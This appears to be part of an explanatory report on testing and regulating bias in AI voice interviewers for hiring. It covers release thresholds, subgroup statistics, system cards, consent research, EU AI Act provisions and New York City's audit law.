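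| User-set mix | Image generation | Weights | Nearly equal gender shares in SDXL | Covers only the groups the developer prepared |

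## Deciding whether a system is fit to release

No remedy removes bias completely, so before release a company has to decide how much bias it will accept and who would bear it. Suppose a firm wants to sell call centres an AI interviewer that asks applicants four questions by voice, scores the answers and recommends whom to invite. The firm rents the underlying audio language model from a developer, and each call centre sets its own pass mark.

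### Purpose and affected groups

The firm needs to state a purpose that is precise enough to test. "Finds the best applicants" is too vague, but "scores how much experience of handling customers the answers show" can be tested, because two people who give the same answers should get the same score. If the employer also wants to know whether callers will understand an applicant, the firm should measure that separately, using listeners who resemble the call centre's customers. If a single "communication" score covered both, nobody could tell whether an applicant had lost marks for their accent or for their answers.

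The firm then lists the groups of people the system will interview. The list should cover gender, race, age and accent, and include people who stammer, are hard of hearing, or call from a noisy room on a cheap phone. Some of them can't do a voice interview at all and need an alternative from the day the system launches. If the firm can't find enough speakers from a group to run a meaningful test, it should record that the system is untested for that group and offer its members a human interviewer.

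### How an average hides a failure

Suppose the system handles interviews correctly for 98% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of applicants, and for only 60% of everyone else. The overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

A firm that requires 95% accuracy would release this system, although it fails two in five people in the smaller group.

The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Raising the larger group's accuracy from 98% to 99% adds 0.95 points to the average. To gain as much from the smaller group, they would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 79%, which is probably far more work.

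A random sample of applicants may not reveal the failure either. Among 1,000 test users, about 50 would come from the smaller group, so the 60% has a margin of error of almost 14 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 people from that group. The firm therefore has to recruit testers group by group and report the worst group's result alongside the average.

### Setting limits before testing

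The firm should write down its limits, and what happens if the system fails to meet them, before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can always choose limits that the system meets.

In a paired test, where speakers with two accents give the same answers, one limit might be that the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores must lie within, say, 0.2 standard deviations of zero. This is better than requiring "no significant difference", a limit that a test with very few speakers would almost always meet. Suppose the scores of two people who say the same words typically differ by half a standard deviation for reasons unrelated to accent. With 100 pairs of speakers, the margin of error would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and a system with no accent bias would pass 95% of the time.

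Whether a limit of 0.2 is strict enough depends on how selective the employer is. At that limit, if scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that passes half of the favoured group passes 42% of the other group, but one that passes only the top 10% of the favoured group passes 6.9% of the other. A limit of 0.05 would raise the 6.9% to about 9%, but testing it with the same reliability takes 16 times as many speakers, or 1,600 pairs. A small firm may find it cheaper to change the design, such as by scoring only a checked transcript, or to tell selective employers not to use the score as a cut-off.

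The firm also needs limits on speech recognition errors, interviews that run out of time, and the share of applicants who give up. It should set a minimum for usefulness too, because a system that gives everyone the same score would pass every paired test.

### Testing the whole system

Testing the speech recogniser and the language model separately can miss problems that arise when they are used together. For example, if the recogniser mishears an applicant, she may have to repeat herself and run out of time for her last answer.

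The firm should therefore run complete interviews, from the sound of the applicant's voice to the employer's shortlist, with the same avatar, time limit and pass mark that real applicants will face. It should also include the recruiter in these tests. In experiments by Allan and colleagues, people's judgements moved towards an AI's biased suggestions, so a recruiter who sees a biased score first may not correct it.

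Test results apply only to the version tested. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the firm has to repeat the tests, because newer models aren't reliably less biased on every task. A contract can require the developer to announce changes and keep the old version available while the firm retests.

### Appeals and monitoring

An applicant who believes the system misjudged her needs a way to reach a person who can change the decision. That reviewer should hear her answers before seeing the AI's score, for the same reason the recruiter should. The firm can keep the recording and transcript so that the applicant can point to where the transcript has "planes" instead of "claims".

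A job applicant also needs a real chance to refuse. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, treats the terms of use as part of a social robot's design, along with its voice and appearance. Users rarely have any influence over these terms, which often fail to secure meaningful consent. The study adopts two aims from an earlier framework, informed refusal and contestability (the ability to challenge a system). It involved only nine people, who each attended three sessions over two weeks, so it can suggest design questions but can't show how common a concern is. An "I agree" button gives an applicant no choice if the only alternative is to withdraw, but she would have one if she could opt for a human interview that carried equal weight.

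The firm can't rely on complaints to reveal problems, because most applicants never learn how the system scored anyone else. Lau and colleagues also found that people's sense of fairness varied even when everyone received the same rejection. The firm should instead have people re-interview a random sample of rejected applicants, oversampling small groups. If they check 100 rejections and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the checks have to continue after the first good result. The firm should also set a limit in advance for suspending the system, because by the time the limit is reached, it will have paying customers and a reason to wait.

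### What developers publish

A firm that rents a model can start with its system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was an early example that covered voice. OpenAI asked the model test questions in synthesised speech, using the company's standard voices and 27 others based on women and men from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 other voices. OpenAI also reported that the model's refusals didn't vary with the voice. It had trained the model to decline questions such as how intelligent a speaker sounds, and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent.

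These tests would detect a model that fails to understand many accents, but averaging over 27 voices can hide a failure on one. If accuracy fell by 27 points for a single voice, the average would fall by one point. The tests also cover only questions with right answers and requests the model should refuse, while later studies found larger differences in open-ended replies and decisions.

The firm can check any newer card in the same way. It should check how many speakers represented each accent, whether the developer reports results for the worst-performing group, whether the voices were real, and whether the tests included long conversations and advice. For an image generator that will supply the interviewer's face, it should look for the exact prompts, the counts by gender and race, and some measure of how alike the members of each group look. Even a thorough card can't replace a test of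 the interviewer, because it doesn't show how the model performs with the firm's own questions, time limit and pass mark.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 176 publications on systems that interpret people's behaviour and found that 79 of them (45%) don't mention ethics or risks. Another 22 mention a risk but do nothing about it, and the remaining 75 report at least one concrete safeguard.

Those safeguards mostly protect privacy. The review counted 76 mentions of privacy risks that researchers had addressed and 28 that they had left open. For discrimination and bias, it counted 14 addressed and 48 open. Privacy has established remedies, such as blurring faces or processing recordings on the user's device, which may explain part of the difference. Bias audits and more varied data appeared mainly as proposals for later work.

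Tests with people are more common than the review's abstract may suggest. Seventy-seven of the publications, or 44%, included some evaluation by people, usually a survey or interviews. Another 89 tested only the system, and ten reported no evaluation. Fewer than one in ten publications examined long-term behaviour, so the field lacks tests of social interaction over time. Unlike an interviewer, a home assistant or companion robot may talk to the same person every day.

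The review covers research published up to August 2025 and doesn't survey commercial products. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify most of the publications, then checked its work. Gemini's agreement with independent human labels on ethical risks was 0.717, where 1 is perfect, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Whether people accept inference from their voice

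In the survey of 1,000 US adults by Holtermann and colleagues, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid voice systems that tailor replies to personal attributes inferred from a user's speech.

Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% expressed strong concern about such inference, compared with 8% of daily users. About a third of daily users said they would continue anyway. A company that asks only its current users may therefore underestimate how many people the practice would deter. Men had 35% lower odds than women of giving a more hesitant answer, and younger people were more hesitant than older ones.

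The sample doesn't represent the whole country, because it consists of native English speakers recruited through an online platform, half of them aged 60 or older by design. It leaves out people who speak English as a second language, who often face the most recognition errors, and people who can't easily complete an online survey, who might gain most from voice. Participants also judged a hypothetical system, and people may be more accepting in practice than their questionnaire answers suggest.

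Consent can't replace testing, because even a well-informed applicant can't consent to everything a model does with her voice. The firm can tell her that it doesn't try to identify her gender or accent, but either could still affect her score.

One reason to bar systems from inferring personal attributes is that people can't easily change their voices, and Holtermann and colleagues argue that they shouldn't have to. People have more control over what they reveal when they type. Systems also guess wrong about some people, including women with low voices, and a wrong guess can insult them or distort the system's reply.

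Some inferences, however, help the speaker. A recogniser that identifies an accent can switch to settings that make fewer errors with it, and a system that recognises a child's voice can apply stricter protections. Testers also need to know which group each speaker belongs to so that they can compare results across groups. A complete ban on such inferences could leave some groups with worse service and make the gap harder to detect.

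Whether a system should infer a personal trait depends largely on whether the task needs that information and whether the system could ask for it instead. When an AI interviewer scores the content of answers, only its speech recogniser needs to process the accent, and it can pass on just the text. For bias tests, volunteers can state their own gender and origin, and the firm can store those answers separately from their applications. The case for inferring age is stronger when the user may be a child, because a child may not give a truthful age.

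### European rules on emotion, disclosure and hiring

The EU's AI Act contains a separate rule for each of these practices, and the rules apply from different dates. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace and limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An AI interviewer therefore may not rate an applicant's enthusiasm from her intonation. The ban does not cover software that infers enthusiasm from a transcript, although dialect or speech-recognition errors may affect its ratings.

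The ban also has no exception for good intentions. An AI interviewer that slows down to help when it detects nervousness in a voice might break it, even if the score ignores the detected emotion. About a year after the Act's first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the absence of earlier cases is weak evidence of how strictly authorities will apply the ban.

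Disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A deployer, here the employer, must tell people if it uses a system to recognise their emotions or categorise them from biometric data. People must get this information by the first interaction. Providers must also mark generated sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

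An applicant will therefore know that the interviewer isn't human, but she may not learn that its scores vary with accent. The duty to announce biometric sorting probably won't help her, because it covers systems whose purpose is to assign people to categories, and the models in many of the studies reacted to voices without doing that.

The hiring rules come closest to requiring the tests described above. The Act classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers to decide who gets an interview. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines say that having a person in the process doesn't by itself change this classification. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that a company outside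 the EU may also be covered if it assesses candidates in the EU.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date this duty starts for hiring systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the amendment's most consequential change. A system released before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an AI interviewer released in November 2027 without these rules ever applying to it. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant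 change, but the text doesn't make this clear. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime, but an applicant has to suspect a problem before relying on it.

Many of the systems people talk to fall outside the hiring rules. The Commission excludes tools that recommend vacancies only to the job seeker who uses them, even if they suggest lower-paid work to women. Such a tool could affect women's careers in much the same way as a biased interviewer.

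The same amendment makes testing easier by allowing companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. This permission now extends to employers and to providers of systems that aren't high-risk, but it explicitly doesn't oblige them to test anything.

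### New York City's audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist a hiring decision must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Dividing that share by the highest share in any group gives the impact ratio, where 1 means equal shares. The law covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

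Measuring the impact ratio at the median score can understate the gap applicants face. If two groups of equal size have average scores 0.3 standard deviations apart, about 56% of one group and 44% of the other score above the joint median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. But if the employer sets a higher cutoff that only 10% of the favoured group passes, the ratio falls to 0.57.

Broad categories can also hide an accent penalty. Suppose one in ten Black applicants has a Nigerian accent and only 20% of them pass, while 50% of all other applicants pass. The overall pass rate for Black applicants is 47%, and the impact ratio is 0.94, so an auditor would see almost no problem. The audit has one advantage over a paired test because it can use real applicants' scores, which include the effects of recognition errors and time limits. But it can't separate those effects from differences in the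 applicants' answers.

Evidence on compliance is discouraging. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders can't check those decisions. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

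The table applies each rule to the AI interviewer and similar systems.

| Rule | Applies from | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2025 | A rating of enthusiasm based on the voice | A lower content score for an accent |
| EU disclosure rules | August 2026 | An avatar that passes for a human recruiter | Unequal scores from a system that identifies itself as AI |
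| EU rules for hiring systems | December 2027 | A new scoring system that its provider never examined for bias | Older systems without a significant redesign; career advice from a personal assistant |
| New York City's audit law | July 2023 (enforcement) | Unequal scores by sex or race, if the employer commissions an audit | Bias by accent, age or disability |

### Dividing the responsibility

None of the three companies can do all the testing. The model's developer can change the weights but doesn't know which questions the interviewer asks. The firm that builds the interviewer can test complete interviews but may never learn who got the job. The employer knows the outcome and sets the pass mark but can't inspect the model. Each could reasonably assume another has checked for bias.

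Under the EU's privacy safeguards, an employer that collects applicants' ethnic origin to test an AI interviewer for bias may not pass those records to the interviewer's maker. The employer therefore has to run the analysis itself and share only results that don't identify anyone. Many employers will need the maker to supply the software and instructions.

A contract can assign each task before release. The developer would supply test results by group and announce model changes. The firm would test complete interviews and set the conditions of use. The employer would monitor pass rates, provide the human alternative and hear appeals. The contract should also say who can suspend the system. If only the firm can, an employer that discovers a problem may still be rejecting people with the system days later.
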